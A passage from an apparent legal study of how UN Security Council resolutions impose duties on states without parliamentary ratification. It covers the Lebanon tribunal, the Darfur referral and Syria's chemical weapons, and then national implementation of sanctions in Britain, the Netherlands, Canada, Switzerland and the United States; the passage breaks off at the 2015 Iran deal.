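Both camps relied on Article 52 of the Lebanese constitution, which sets out how Lebanon ratifies treaties. In the English text published by CYRILLA, an online database of laws, the president negotiates and ratifies treaties "in agreement with the Prime Minister", but no treaty counts as ratified until the cabinet approves it. Parliament must also approve commercial treaties, treaties involving the state's finances, and in general those that Lebanon cannot renounce every year.

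Lahoud objected to the first two steps. According to the Associated Press, he said that Siniora had violated the constitution by sending Lebanon's approval to the United Nations. He told JURIST (2006), a legal news site, that he had been among the first to call for an international investigation and supported a tribunal. But he considered the cabinet's vote unconstitutional because he believed the cabinet had lost its legitimacy when one of the country's main religious communities withdrew its ministers. The constitution's preamble gave him some support, since it denies legitimacy to any authority that contradicts the pact of coexistence between the communities.

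Siniora's side argued that the government still stood because only six of its 24 ministers had resigned, and under the constitution a government falls when it loses more than a third. The constitution also lets the cabinet insist on a decision after the president has asked it to reconsider, which helps explain the second vote in November.

Siniora had the better argument about the cabinet, but the agreement still needed parliament's approval. It involved the state's finances, since Lebanon was to pay 49 per cent of the tribunal's costs. Siniora did not dispute this, and told Ban that a majority of deputies were ready to "formally ratify" the agreement if they could meet. Both camps therefore accepted that Lebanon had not ratified it, but they disagreed about whether Berri was obstructing a majority or refusing to deal with an unlawful government.

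Lebanon's constitution requires the president to call an extraordinary session of parliament if a majority of deputies request one, according to *Lebanon constitutional law*, a Library of Congress guide. This can help when parliament is out of session, but it was of little use in the spring of 2007, when an ordinary session had already begun and the Speaker would not hold a sitting.

### Resolution 1757

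The Council voted on 30 May 2007. The record of the UN Security Council's *5685th meeting* (2007) shows ten votes in favour, one more than the minimum, and none against. China, Indonesia, Qatar, Russia and South Africa abstained. All five said they wanted Hariri's killers brought to justice but objected to the method.

South Africa's ambassador, Dumisani Kumalo, denied that the Council had the right to "bypass the procedures required by the Lebanese Constitution". He found this inconsistent with the Council's repeated calls to respect Lebanon's sovereignty, and thought the Council was taking sides in Lebanese politics. China's ambassador said the Council would override Lebanon's legislature by deciding when the text took effect, and would set a precedent for interfering in the "legislative independence" of a state.

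Indonesia appealed most directly to the Charter. Its representative argued that the draft changed the meaning of Article 19 of the agreement, and that ratification was a domestic matter protected by Article 2(7) of the Charter. He acknowledged that Article 2(7) makes an exception for Chapter VII enforcement measures, but said the Council still should not interpret a state's constitutional requirements, let alone take them over.

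Qatar objected to the use of Chapter VII, arguing that Article 25 would make the decision binding anyway. Brazil, Algeria and Jordan had made the same argument about resolution 1540. It is weaker here because ratification is so clearly an internal matter. Outside Chapter VII, the Council could not have relied on the exception in Article 2(7), and Indonesia's objection would have been very hard to answer. The British ambassador, Sir Emyr Jones Parry, therefore understated the role of Chapter VII when he said that it "carries no connotation" other than making the resolution binding.

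Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, objected that a treaty between two parties "by definition" cannot enter into force by the decision of only one of them, and that the Council is an organ of one of the parties, the UN. Russia had wanted the Council to order that the agreement be carried out, without purporting to bring it into force. Churkin added that the Council had previously used Chapter VII to set up tribunals only for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The Lebanon tribunal would try murder and terrorism under Lebanese criminal law.

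Churkin described the earlier tribunals correctly, but the Charter does not limit the Council to international crimes. Article 39 requires a threat to the peace, and the Council had already found in 2005 that Hariri's assassination was one. Because the tribunal applied Lebanese law, defendants also could not complain that the Council had invented the offence.

The sponsors relied on the request from Lebanon's government and on months of failed mediation. Jones Parry said this was "not a capricious intervention" but a response to a government that had asked for help with a deadlock. The American ambassador, Zalmay Khalilzad, would have preferred ratification but said opponents of the tribunal had made sure it could not happen. Peru voted in favour and asked that the case not become a precedent. Lebanon's acting foreign minister, Tarek Mitri, thanked the Council and the states that had abstained.

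Ordinarily, a government's request would largely answer a complaint about sovereignty, since the government speaks for the state abroad. But Lebanon's leaders disagreed about who could speak for it. Churkin pointed out that Lahoud had also written to the United Nations, and that the sponsors had mentioned only Siniora's letter in the preamble.

### Did a treaty enter into force?

Under the resolution, printed in the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes Establishment of Special Tribunal* (2007), "the provisions of the annexed document" would "enter into force on 10 June 2007" unless Lebanon's government first notified the United Nations that it had met its legal requirements. The annexed document was the unratified agreement, with the tribunal's statute attached. UN News' *UN takes steps for establishment of Special Tribunal for Lebanon* (2007) reported that Lebanon missed the deadline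 and the United Nations began setting up the tribunal.

Lawyers could explain the result in two ways. The Council may have supplied the consent that Lebanon had never given, bringing a treaty between Lebanon and the United Nations into force. Or there may have been no treaty, only a Council order that copied the text of a failed agreement. Lebanon had the same obligations in either case, but the legal position differed considerably.

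| Question | If a treaty entered into force | If the resolution imposed the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Source of Lebanon's duties | Its agreement with the United Nations | Article 25 of the Charter |
| Effect of the missing vote in parliament | Probably fatal, because Lebanon never gave its final consent | None in international law |
| Conflict with Lebanon's other treaties | No special priority | Priority under Article 103 |
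| Who could end the duties early | Lebanon and the United Nations together | The Council |

The question reached the tribunal's judges in 2012. The prosecutor had charged four men linked to Hezbollah, Salim Ayyash, Mustafa Badreddine, Hussein Oneissi and Assad Sabra. None was in custody, so the judges had decided to try them in their absence. Their court-appointed lawyers argued that the tribunal did not lawfully exist. Oneissi's lawyers said that a Council resolution cannot legally bring a treaty into force, and that the Council had abused its powers by imposing one that Lebanon had not ratified. Ayyash's lawyers relied on breaches of the Lebanese constitution.

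In July the Trial Chamber held that resolution 1757 was the tribunal's "sole legal basis", so it did not need to consider the Lebanese constitution. According to JURIST's *Lebanon tribunal confirms jurisdiction over accused Hariri assassins* (2012), the chamber also noted that Lebanon had complied with the resolution and had never argued that the Council had violated its sovereignty. On the defendants' right to a court "established by law", JURIST quotes the chamber's conclusion that the Council was competent to create one and that the tribunal's rules guaranteed a fair trial.

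In the Special Tribunal for Lebanon's *Decision on the Defence Appeals* (2012), the five appeal judges were unanimous about the legal basis. They relied first on the wording of the Council's resolution, which brought into force "provisions" of an "annexed document" and did not refer to the entry into force of an agreement. The annex still used the word "agreement" because the Council had given Lebanon the option of ratifying, which would have made the word accurate. When the deadline passed without ratification, the provisions took effect through the Council's own powers.

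Next, the judges looked for precedents. In 1963 Iraq and Kuwait had signed minutes recognising their border, but Iraq had not ratified them. In resolution 687, after the Gulf War, the Council demanded that both countries respect that border. The judges thought the Council had made the content of the minutes binding under Chapter VII without turning the minutes into a treaty. The judges saw the same method in resolution 1373's use of the financing convention.

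The last step was Lebanon's consent, which it gave as a founding member of the United Nations when it accepted the Charter and agreed to carry out Security Council decisions under Chapter VII. Its government had also asked for the tribunal and cooperated with it.

The judges' reading avoids Churkin's objection, since the Council needs no second party to issue an order. But the text is slightly less clear than they suggested, because "enter into force" is the standard phrase for treaties. The Council debate also leaves some doubt. Before the vote, Churkin had described the draft as putting a treaty into force, and no sponsor corrected him afterwards. Slovakia's representative said that the Council was ensuring "the implementation of the agreement". The International Court of Justice had said in its Kosovo opinion that judges may consider such statements, but the majority cited the meeting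 record only for the vote.

Their conclusion is still the better one, because if two readings are possible and only one gives the resolution a lawful effect, a court has good reason to choose it. The judges did not decide whether the Council could ever replace a state's consent to a treaty, but they observed in a footnote that treaties require the consent of both parties, which suggests they doubted it. They also refused, by four votes to one, to review whether the Council had been entitled to adopt the resolution.

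#### What the order achieved

Resolution 1757 worked in the sense that the tribunal opened near The Hague in March 2009 and Lebanon paid its share of the costs. In January 2011 Hezbollah and its allies brought down the government, then led by Hariri's son Saad, largely because of the tribunal. They were strong in the next cabinet, but it still paid Lebanon's contribution that November.

The order was also narrower than the Council's resolution on the Yugoslavia tribunal, which obliged every state to cooperate. The annexed agreement put duties only on Lebanon, so Syria and Iran, which supported Hezbollah, had no duty under it to arrest anyone or hand over evidence.

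In August 2020 the Trial Chamber convicted Ayyash and acquitted Oneissi, Sabra and a fifth defendant, Hassan Merhi. Badreddine had died in Syria in 2016. The appeal judges convicted Merhi and Oneissi in March 2022. The tribunal closed at the end of 2023 with none of the convicted men in custody.

### Darfur and the International Criminal Court

Two years before the Lebanon vote, the Council had extended a treaty court's jurisdiction to a state that had not ratified the treaty. The International Criminal Court normally has jurisdiction only over crimes committed on the territory of a state that has accepted its jurisdiction, or by that state's nationals. Under Article 13(b) of the Rome Statute, the Council, acting under Chapter VII, can also refer a situation to the court's prosecutor.

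Sudan had signed the Rome Statute in September 2000 but never ratified it. From 2003, government forces and allied Janjaweed militias attacked civilians in the western region of Darfur during a war with rebel groups. A UN commission of inquiry recommended that the Council refer the situation to the International Criminal Court. The Council did so on 31 March 2005 in resolution 1593, by 11 votes to none, with Algeria, Brazil, China and the United States abstaining.

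The Council decided that Sudan "shall cooperate fully" with the court, without making it a party to the Rome Statute. Sudan's duty therefore came from the Charter, as Lebanon's later did. The Council recognised that other states outside the treaty had no obligations under it, and only urged them to help. The United States, which had refused to join the court, also obtained an exception for personnel whom states outside the treaty sent to UN or African Union operations in Sudan. Only the sending state's courts could try them for acts connected with the operation.

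In May 2019 the court's appeal judges ruled on what the words "cooperate fully" required. Jordan, a party to the Rome Statute, had failed to arrest Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, when he attended a summit there in 2017, and said that he had immunity as a head of state. The judges held that the resolution placed Sudan, which had declined to ratify the statute, under the same duties of cooperation as a party, so Sudan could not rely on its president's immunity against the court.

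The judges were more careful about criminal liability. Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a Janjaweed leader, argued that the court could not try him for crimes in a statute that did not apply in Sudan when he acted. In November 2021 the appeal judges rejected his argument but held that, when the accused acted in a state outside the treaty, judges must check both that the crime is in the Rome Statute and that the law that applied to him at the time made it reasonable to expect such a charge. Boutros-Ghali had dealt with the same difficulty in 1993 by limiting the Yugoslavia tribunal to settled customary law.

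Sudan's government rejected the referral from the start. The court issued warrants for al-Bashir in 2009 and 2010, but he kept travelling abroad until the army removed him from power in 2019. The judges reported Sudan's refusals to the Council, which took no action. The prosecutor suspended active investigations in Darfur in December 2014 for that reason. Abd-Al-Rahman surrendered in the Central African Republic in 2020. In October 2025 the court convicted him on 27 counts, the first conviction to come from a Council referral.

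Lebanon and Sudan both had a binding duty without ratification, but compliance depended heavily on the government of the day. In Lebanon, Prime Minister Siniora wanted the tribunal and lacked only a parliamentary vote, so the Council could remove the obstacle for him. In Sudan, the International Criminal Court was investigating the head of state, and no wording in a resolution could remove that obstacle.

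### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria did join the treaty in question, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in 2013, but the Council made the treaty's duties start sooner and set tighter deadlines. On 21 August, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria acceded to the convention on 14 September. Accession has the same effect as signing and ratifying, but the convention binds a new member only after 30 days, in this case on 14 October.

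The Council did not wait. On 27 September the governing council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, approved a special timetable for Syria. Later that day the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2118, with the timetable annexed, and decided that Syria "shall comply with all aspects" of it. Syria had to destroy its equipment for producing chemical weapons and filling munitions by 1 November and eliminate the whole programme by mid-2014.

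Resolution 2118 also bound Syria before the convention took effect for it. The Council decided that Syria must not use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer chemical weapons, which covers much of the convention's central ban. That duty was separate from the treaty and had no end date, so it would still have bound Syria if Syria had left the convention, which a party can do on 90 days' notice.

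The drafters found that the use of chemical weapons in Syria was a threat to international peace and security, wrote the main duties with "decides", and recalled Article 25 in the preamble. They did not invoke Chapter VII as the basis for these orders because Russia did not want a text that others could use to justify force. The resolution is plainly binding under the Namibia test, and it was much better drafted for that purpose than the 2024 Gaza ceasefire text.

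The plan worked for the weapons that Syria declared, and the last of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals left the country in June 2014. But a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW later found that Syrian government forces had used chlorine in 2014 and 2015, and sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017.

The Council decided in resolution 2118 to "impose measures under Chapter VII" if Syria failed to comply. Any such measures still required a new vote. On 28 February 2017 nine members voted for sanctions over the chlorine attacks, but Russia and China vetoed them.

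## What a resolution changes in national law

The Council's order that Syria give up its chemical weapons put a duty on Syria's government, but most Council orders work only if private people and companies also change what they do. Freezing a terrorist's money, for example, requires banks to refuse to pay it out, and banks are not UN members and have not agreed under Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions.

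Any binding Council decision can create a duty to other states that a state's legislature never approved. Whether people and companies inside the state must then obey depends on national law, which may require a new statute or may already let ministers act alone. People who complain that the Council "bypasses" parliaments therefore tend to confuse the state's international duty with the duties of those inside it. A state can owe the duty internationally while its own courts refuse to enforce it, as was partly the case in Britain for six days in February 2010.

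### Why national law is no excuse

Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not rely on its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. The Charter is a treaty, so a government that ignores a Council decision cannot cite its constitution or a lost vote in parliament as a defence. The convention does not apply to treaties older than itself, such as the Charter, but lawyers generally regard Article 27 as a statement of customary law.

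The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set out what follows when a state breaks an international duty. Under the articles, international law alone determines whether a state has done wrong, even if its conduct was lawful at home. The conduct of legislatures and courts counts as conduct of the state. A parliament can therefore put its country in breach by voting down an asset freeze that a resolution requires, just as a minister can by ignoring the resolution.

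Article 46 of the Vienna Convention lets a state invalidate its consent to a treaty if it gave that consent in breach of its own rules on who can conclude treaties. But the breach must have been "manifest", meaning obvious to any other state acting normally and in good faith, and the rule must be of fundamental importance. Nigeria made this argument at the International Court of Justice over a 1975 declaration on its sea border with Cameroon. Its head of state had signed the declaration, but Nigeria said its ruling military council had never approved it. The Court rejected the argument in 2002, noting that states have no general duty to keep track of constitutional developments in other countries.

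Article 46 is even less useful against a resolution, because the only consent a government could challenge is its acceptance of the Charter, which would mean arguing that it had never validly joined the United Nations. Under Article 45 of the convention, a state also loses this argument if it has accepted the treaty by its conduct, and decades of voting and paying contributions would surely count as such conduct. Article 46 could have mattered in Lebanon's case only if resolution 1757 had brought a treaty into force, and the tribunal's judges held that it had not.

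### How an order to states reaches a bank

Lawyers divide legal systems into monist ones, which treat international law as part of national law, and dualist ones, where an international rule has no domestic effect until a national instrument implements it. Most countries mix the two.

The Netherlands is close to the monist end of the spectrum. Under Article 93 of its constitution, rules in treaties and in "resolutions by international institutions" can bind everyone in the country once the government has published them, if their content is suitable for direct application. Under Article 94, Dutch courts must disregard a statute that conflicts with such a rule.

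Suppose the Council's sanctions committee on Al-Qaida lists a person with savings in a Dutch bank. Even in the Dutch system, a prosecutor could hardly charge the bank with breaking the resolution if it failed to freeze the savings. The Council tells "states" to freeze funds and sets no penalty, and the Dutch constitution forbids punishing an act that was not already an offence by law. The order is not self-executing, meaning that courts cannot apply it directly without further legislation. Instead, a European Union (EU) regulation requires banks in all member states to freeze the funds, and a Dutch minister makes it an offence to break that regulation, using powers under the Sanctions Act of 1977.

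The United Kingdom is the standard example of a dualist system. In the UK Supreme Court's *Her Majesty's Treasury v Mohammed Jabar Ahmed and others (FC)* (2010), Lord Phillips restated the rule that the government can make treaties, but they create no duties for citizens until Parliament incorporates them into domestic law. Parliament provided for Council decisions in advance through the *United Nations Act 1946*, which lets the government make whatever provision appears "necessary or expedient" to apply measures the Council has called for under Article 41. The government does so by Order in Council, a decree that ministers draft and the monarch formally approves. An Order can create crimes, and although the government must lay it before Parliament, neither House votes on it.

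Two company directors went to prison for breaking one such Order. In August 1990 the Council ordered states to stop people in their territory from sending funds to Iraq, in a passage quoted in The National Archives' *R v Forsyth & Anor*. Mabey & Johnson, a British bridge builder, later paid kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's government to win a contract. The company's directors argued that the Order against such payments was invalid because ministers had made it in 2000, ten years after the resolution. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2011. The directors were convicted under the Order, because the resolution alone did not make their payments a crime.

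The difference between the two systems therefore matters less for sanctions than their labels suggest, because in both a national or European rule has to specify what the bank must do and set the penalty. Who may write that rule matters more, and many legislatures have given ministers that power. India's *United Nations (Security Council) Act, 1947* (Ministry of External Affairs, 1947) lets the central government carry out Article 41 measures by publishing an order in the official gazette, which may include punishments for those who disobey. This weakens Nambiar's 2004 complaint about outside standards on matters within Parliament's jurisdiction, since India's legislature had long before let the executive apply such measures.

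### The British asset freezes

When Parliament debated the 1946 Act, speakers were thinking of sanctions against aggressor states. The MP W. S. Morrison praised the procedure for its "necessary combination of speed and authority". According to Lord Hope, who gave the leading judgment in the Ahmed case, nobody in either House suggested that the Council might require coercive measures against a state's own citizens.

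Two sets of resolutions changed that. From 1999 the Council ordered states to freeze the assets of the Taliban, and then of people linked to Osama bin Laden. A committee of all the Council's members listed the targets. Resolution 1373 added a general duty to freeze terrorists' assets and left each state to identify the people concerned. Britain implemented both sets under the 1946 Act, and by 2006 it had a Terrorism Order for resolution 1373 and an Al-Qaida and Taliban Order for the committee's list.

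Three of the five men who challenged the Orders were brothers from East London, Mohammed Jabar Ahmed, Mohammed Azmir Khan and Michael Marteen. In August 2007 the Treasury wrote that it had reasonable grounds to suspect that each was, or might be, someone who facilitated terrorism. It later alleged links to Al-Qaida but withheld much of the evidence as too sensitive. Police had never arrested or charged the brothers. The freezes had no time limit, anyone who gave them money without a Treasury licence committed a crime, and all three marriages broke down.

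The fourth man, Mohammed al-Ghabra, was subject to both Orders. The Treasury froze his assets in December 2006. A few days later the Foreign Office told him that the Council's committee had also listed him and that the listing bound every member state. He learned only later that Britain had asked the committee to list him.

Hani El Sayed Sabaei Youssef, an Egyptian living in London, was on the list at the request of another government, which refused to let Britain identify it. By June 2009 Britain wanted him removed, but the committee decides by consensus and some members would not agree. The Treasury still kept his assets frozen, and until shortly before the appeal his wife had to report every household purchase to it, including her children's.

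### What the Supreme Court decided

On 27 January 2010 all seven judges of the UK Supreme Court held that ministers had no power to make the Terrorism Order. The Council had ordered states to freeze the assets of people who "commit, or attempt to commit, terrorist acts", and most of the judges thought the Treasury had gone too far by covering people it merely suspected. Lord Rodger disagreed on that point, reasoning that much intelligence is too fragmentary to support more than suspicion. He still found the Order invalid because only Parliament could create permanent powers of this kind.

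The judges relied on what British lawyers call the principle of legality. Parliament may override basic rights, but, as Lord Hoffmann said in an earlier case, they "cannot be overridden by general or ambiguous words". The phrase "necessary or expedient" was too general to authorise depriving a person of the use of his property indefinitely.

The Al-Qaida Order was a harder case because on this point it matched the Council's instructions exactly. It froze the assets of anyone the committee listed, and the judges struck down that part by six votes to one. A British court could confirm that a person's name was on the list but could not examine why. Lord Brown dissented because the Charter required Britain to freeze these assets, and he saw no purpose in making Parliament vote on something it could not properly refuse. Lord Rodger replied that Parliament could pass a statute in the same terms,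 but that such a system "should not pass unnoticed in the democratic process".

Lord Brown was right that a vote in Parliament would not change Britain's international duty. But a debate could affect safeguards, such as how often the Treasury must review an asset freeze, and it would put ministers' reasons on the record. His objection did not apply to the Terrorism Order, because Britain had a real choice about whom that order covered.

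The men also invoked the European Convention on Human Rights, but the court followed its 2007 ruling on detention in Iraq and held that Article 103 gave the Charter priority over that convention as well. However, Article 103 only applies to conflicts between international agreements, and the court decided the case on rights from British common law. The EU's highest court had reached a similar result in 2008, when it annulled the EU's freeze on the assets of a listed man named Kadi.

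Lord Hope held the freeze on Youssef's assets unlawful in Britain, but added that while Youssef stayed on the list, the United Kingdom "is bound by article 25 of the Charter" to freeze them.

### The emergency statute

The Treasury asked the UK Supreme Court to suspend its order for up to eight weeks, so that banks would not release the money before Parliament could act. On 4 February the court refused by six votes to one, because the Orders had never been valid and a suspension might have suggested that they still had legal force. Lord Hope dissented, partly because Britain might breach its international obligations.

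The government introduced a bill the next day. The House of Commons passed it on 8 February, the Lords on 9 February, and it became law on 10 February. According to HM Treasury's explanatory notes, *Terrorist Asset-Freezing (Temporary Provisions) Act 2010* (2010), the statute deemed the Terrorism Orders valid until the end of the year. It also protected banks that had kept accounts frozen between 4 and 10 February, when they might have had no legal right to do so. According to the notes, the Treasury was freezing about £151,000 belonging to 33 people, an average of less than £5,000 each.

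Parliament passed the permanent statute in December 2010, this time changing the rules. The table compares them with those of three other Commonwealth countries, which the judges had also considered. The table covers only people whom the Council's committee had not named.

| Rule | Who made it | When the state could freeze assets |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2006 Order | Ministers | On reasonable suspicion, with no time limit |
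| Canada, regulations | Ministers | On reasonable grounds to believe that the person is involved in terrorism |
| Australia, 2002 statute | Parliament | If the minister is satisfied that the person is involved |
| New Zealand, 2002 statute | Parliament | If the prime minister reasonably believes it; for 30 days on suspicion |
| United Kingdom, December 2010 statute | Parliament | If the Treasury reasonably believes it and the freeze is necessary to protect the public; one year, renewable; up to 30 days on suspicion |

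The British terms come from *Final designations*, part of the official notes on the Act. They are close to those New Zealand's parliament had chosen eight years earlier. Canada's ministers also set a stricter test than Britain's, and did so without a new statute. The improvement was limited, and JUSTICE and Liberty's *Terrorist Asset Freezing etc Bill House of Commons Committee Stage* (2010) objected that the Treasury could still freeze the assets of people who had not been convicted, charged or even arrested.

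### Were ministers using the Council to avoid Parliament?

In Britain, the United Nations Act 1946 lets the government carry out Security Council sanctions by Order. In 1999 a Commons committee recommended that both Houses vote on these Orders. The government refused, because Britain would breach its obligations if Parliament rejected one. Two years later, the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 gave the Treasury a separate power to freeze assets, but both Houses had to approve each order, and each lapsed after two years. Lord Hope thought the Treasury might well have been able to use this power against the brothers in Ahmed v HM Treasury, but it used the 1946 Act, which required no vote.

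He also noted that the government helps make the resolutions, because it represents Britain on the Council. He found it unacceptable that the government should then have unlimited discretion over how to apply them at home. In Al-Ghabra's case, for example, British officials asked an international committee to list him, and then told him that the listing was binding on Britain.

The government had some real reasons for using an Order. The 2001 power covers only threats to Britain's economy, nationals or residents, while resolution 1373 requires states to act also against people who finance attacks elsewhere. An Order was also a sensible first step in October 2001, less than two weeks after the resolution. Lord Rodger would have accepted one for a short period until Parliament could replace it. But urgency cannot explain the 2006 Order, which ministers made five years later.

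The 1946 Act, a British statute that Parliament could have amended at any time, let ministers avoid a vote. The Council's decisions gave ministers occasions to use the Act and a strong argument for doing so. Those decisions also put pressure on Parliament when it did vote in 2010, because rejecting the bill would have risked a breach of the Charter.

The UK's *Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018* makes it easier to keep sanctions regulations in force when they carry out a UN obligation. Most sanctions regulations under the Act lapse after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, but those that carry out a UN obligation stay in force unless one House votes to annul them. Section 8 also lets ministers impose prohibitions not authorised elsewhere in that part of the Act, if they consider them appropriate for complying with a UN obligation.

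The power in section 8 is broad enough to cover subjects that nobody discussed in 2018. In a 2017 report on the bill, the House of Lords Constitution Committee cited the Ahmed case and accepted that ministers would have to make most sanctions rules, but called it "constitutionally unacceptable" to let them create crimes carrying up to ten years in prison. Parliament kept that power in the final Act. A court could still apply the principle of legality to a regulation that went too far, but it would be harder to argue that Parliament had not foreseen sanctions against individuals.

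### Delay and refusal elsewhere

A Canadian judge avoided a conflict between the Council's sanctions and the constitution by reading the sanctions narrowly. Abousfian Abdelrazik, a Canadian citizen on the Council's Al-Qaida list, was stranded in Sudan and living in the Canadian embassy. His government said the travel ban and asset freeze prevented it from bringing him home. But the Council had expressly left states free to admit their own nationals. In June 2009 Justice Russel Zinn held that the government had violated Abdelrazik's constitutional right to enter Canada and ordered it to bring him back. He also criticised the sanctions committee's procedure, in which a government that proposes a name also votes on it, writing that "the accuser is also the judge". Abdelrazik flew home that month.

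The Dutch courts had more freedom, because the Council had left the method to states. In resolution 1737, the Council called on states to prevent specialised teaching of Iranians in subjects that could help Iran's nuclear programme. The Dutch government responded by barring Iranian nationals from certain master's courses and nuclear sites without an exemption. Several people affected sued, and in December 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court agreed with the lower courts that the ban was discriminatory. The government could not rely on Article 103, since it could have carried out the resolution without excluding people by nationality.

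In March 2010, Switzerland's parliament completed a motion under which the country would stop applying sanctions to some people on the UN terrorism list. The motion covered people who had been listed for more than three years without facing a court or having any independent body to appeal to, and only if no judicial authority had charged them and no new evidence had appeared against them. The government informed the Council that month. Refusing to apply the sanctions on these grounds would still have breached the Charter. The Council did not punish Switzerland for the announcement, and in June 2011 it made it harder for a single government to keep someone on the Al-Qaida list.

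## The United States: the Council and the Senate

The US Congress passed a law that violated a Council embargo almost forty years before Switzerland's parliament voted against some of the UN's terrorism sanctions, and a US court held that it had no power to stop the violation. The president needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate to ratify a treaty, but alone decides how the US ambassador votes in the Council. Senators have accused presidents of using that Council vote to get what the Senate would not approve, most forcefully over the Iran nuclear deal in 2015 and the nuclear test ban in 2016.

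### What section 5 lets the president do

The Senate consented to the Charter in July 1945, and that December Congress passed the United Nations Participation Act. Because this was an ordinary statute, the House of Representatives voted on it too. The act requires the ambassador to cast "any and all votes" as the president instructs. Section 5 covers carrying out sanctions at home.

The current wording is in the U.S. Code's *Economic and communication sanctions pursuant to United Nations Security Council Resolution*. The power arises when the Council calls on the United States to apply measures it has decided on "pursuant to article 41". The president may then, "to the extent necessary to apply such measures", investigate, regulate or prohibit:

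- economic relations;
- rail, sea, air, postal, telegraphic and radio links, and other means of communication.

Orders under section 5 can cover only dealings between a foreign country, its nationals or anyone in it and the United States or anyone under its jurisdiction, or dealings that involve property under American jurisdiction. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Until 2010 the maximum was ten years and $10,000.

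On 17 May 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, the Council imposed an arms embargo on the country. Nine days later, without a vote in Congress, President Clinton issued an order citing section 5 and the laws on arms exports. It barred anyone from supplying Rwanda with weapons from American territory and barred Americans from doing so from anywhere.

Section 5 is narrower than the British United Nations Act, which lets ministers do whatever seems "necessary or expedient". Recommendations do not trigger section 5, and neither do decisions that rest only on Article 25. It does not extend to armed force, since section 6 requires Congress to approve any agreement that would put American troops at the Council's disposal. It covers foreign dealings, so it would support only part of a Council rule on AI, for example. Its wording on property is looser, but a president who used it to ban something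 Americans do among themselves would be stretching a sanctions law a long way.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 also lets presidents restrict foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency, with or without a Council decision, and presidents now usually cite it in sanctions orders. For ordinary sanctions, a Council vote therefore seldom gives a president a power that Congress had withheld.

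### When Congress legislates against a resolution

In 1965 the white minority government of Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, declared independence from Britain. The Council ordered an embargo on trade with it in December 1966, with the United States voting in favour, and widened the embargo in 1968. President Johnson applied both resolutions through orders under section 5.

Congress undid part of this in 1971. The Byrd Amendment barred the president from prohibiting imports of a strategic material from a non-communist country while the United States was importing the same material from communist countries. Russia had supplied 60 per cent of the country's metallurgical chromite in 1970, so the amendment reopened the trade in Rhodesian chrome. The Treasury issued a licence, and companies began importing the chrome.

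Charles Diggs, a Democratic congressman from Michigan, sued to stop them. The other plaintiffs included Rhodesian exiles unable to go home and a church body whose missionaries Rhodesia had deported. In *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the plaintiffs could sue because the embargo was meant to help people in their position, but it ruled against them. The judges wrote that Congress had acted "in blatant disregard of our treaty undertakings", but that it may denounce a treaty if it sees fit, and the other branches can do nothing about it.

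The plaintiffs made the more ambitious argument that the Charter has more force than an ordinary treaty and that Congress could escape a Council embargo only by withdrawing the United States from the United Nations. The judges found no evidence that the United States had joined on those terms.

The American duty under the Charter did not change. In February 1972 the Council declared that any law allowing imports of Rhodesian chrome "would be contrary to the obligations of States". American firms could lawfully ignore the declaration, and GAO (1977), a report by the congressional auditors, described them as "legally not complying" with the sanctions. In March 1977 Congress halted the chrome imports and gave the president's Rhodesian orders precedence over any other law. For about five years, the United States had openly breached a binding decision that it had voted for.

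### When Congress has not acted

Diggs sued again, this time over Namibia, which South Africa was still occupying. In resolution 301 of 1971, the Council had called on states to avoid dealings that "may entrench" South African authority there. An American company wanted to import Namibian seal furs and needed a waiver of a law protecting marine mammals. Commerce Department officials travelled to South Africa to discuss the harvest. The State Department had told the Commerce Department in writing that approving the imports would breach US international obligations.

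In *Diggs v. Richardson* (1976), the D.C. Circuit assumed for the sake of argument that resolution 301 bound the United States, but dismissed the case because it held that the resolution was not self-executing. The resolution's provisions "call upon governments to take certain action" and give individuals no rights. The court thought "entrench" was a standard for diplomats to apply and foreign to the work of American courts. It left open whether a Council decision could ever be self-executing, so a plaintiff with a more precise text, such as an order to freeze a named person's funds, might have had a better chance.

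The Supreme Court made that much less likely in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). In 2004 the International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States had failed to tell 51 Mexican prisoners they could contact their consulate, and that American courts had to review their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply, but Texas refused in the case of José Ernesto Medellín, who was on death row for murder.

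Under Article 94 of the Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the International Court's decisions in cases to which it is a party. Chief Justice Roberts read this as a promise that governments and legislatures would act later, and he quoted the 1976 Namibia ruling in support. The judgment bound the United States internationally, but it would not be law in Texas unless Congress made it so. The president could not make it law himself, because his statutory power to represent the country at the United Nations gave him no "unilateral authority to create domestic law". Texas executed Medellín that August.

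The ruling concerned Article 94, not Article 25, in which members "agree to accept and carry out" the Council's decisions. The word "accept" is weak evidence that Article 25 has a more immediate effect, because both articles contain promises by states and the Supreme Court borrowed its reasoning from a case about a Council resolution. Without a statute, a president could probably still comply with a resolution in matters under direct presidential control, such as diplomacy or military activity, but could not use it to override state law or create new duties for private companies.

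### The Iran deal and resolution 2231

On 14 July 2015 the five permanent members, Germany, the European Union and Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Vienna. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in exchange for sanctions relief. President Obama never sent the deal to the Senate as a treaty. The State Department later told Congress that the deal was a set of political commitments, not a treaty or an executive agreement (a binding agreement that presidents make without the Senate).

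Congress had expected this and in May had passed a law that gave it 60 days to review the deal, during which the president could not lift the sanctions that Congress had imposed. The administration submitted the text to Congress on 19 July, and the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2231 the next day.

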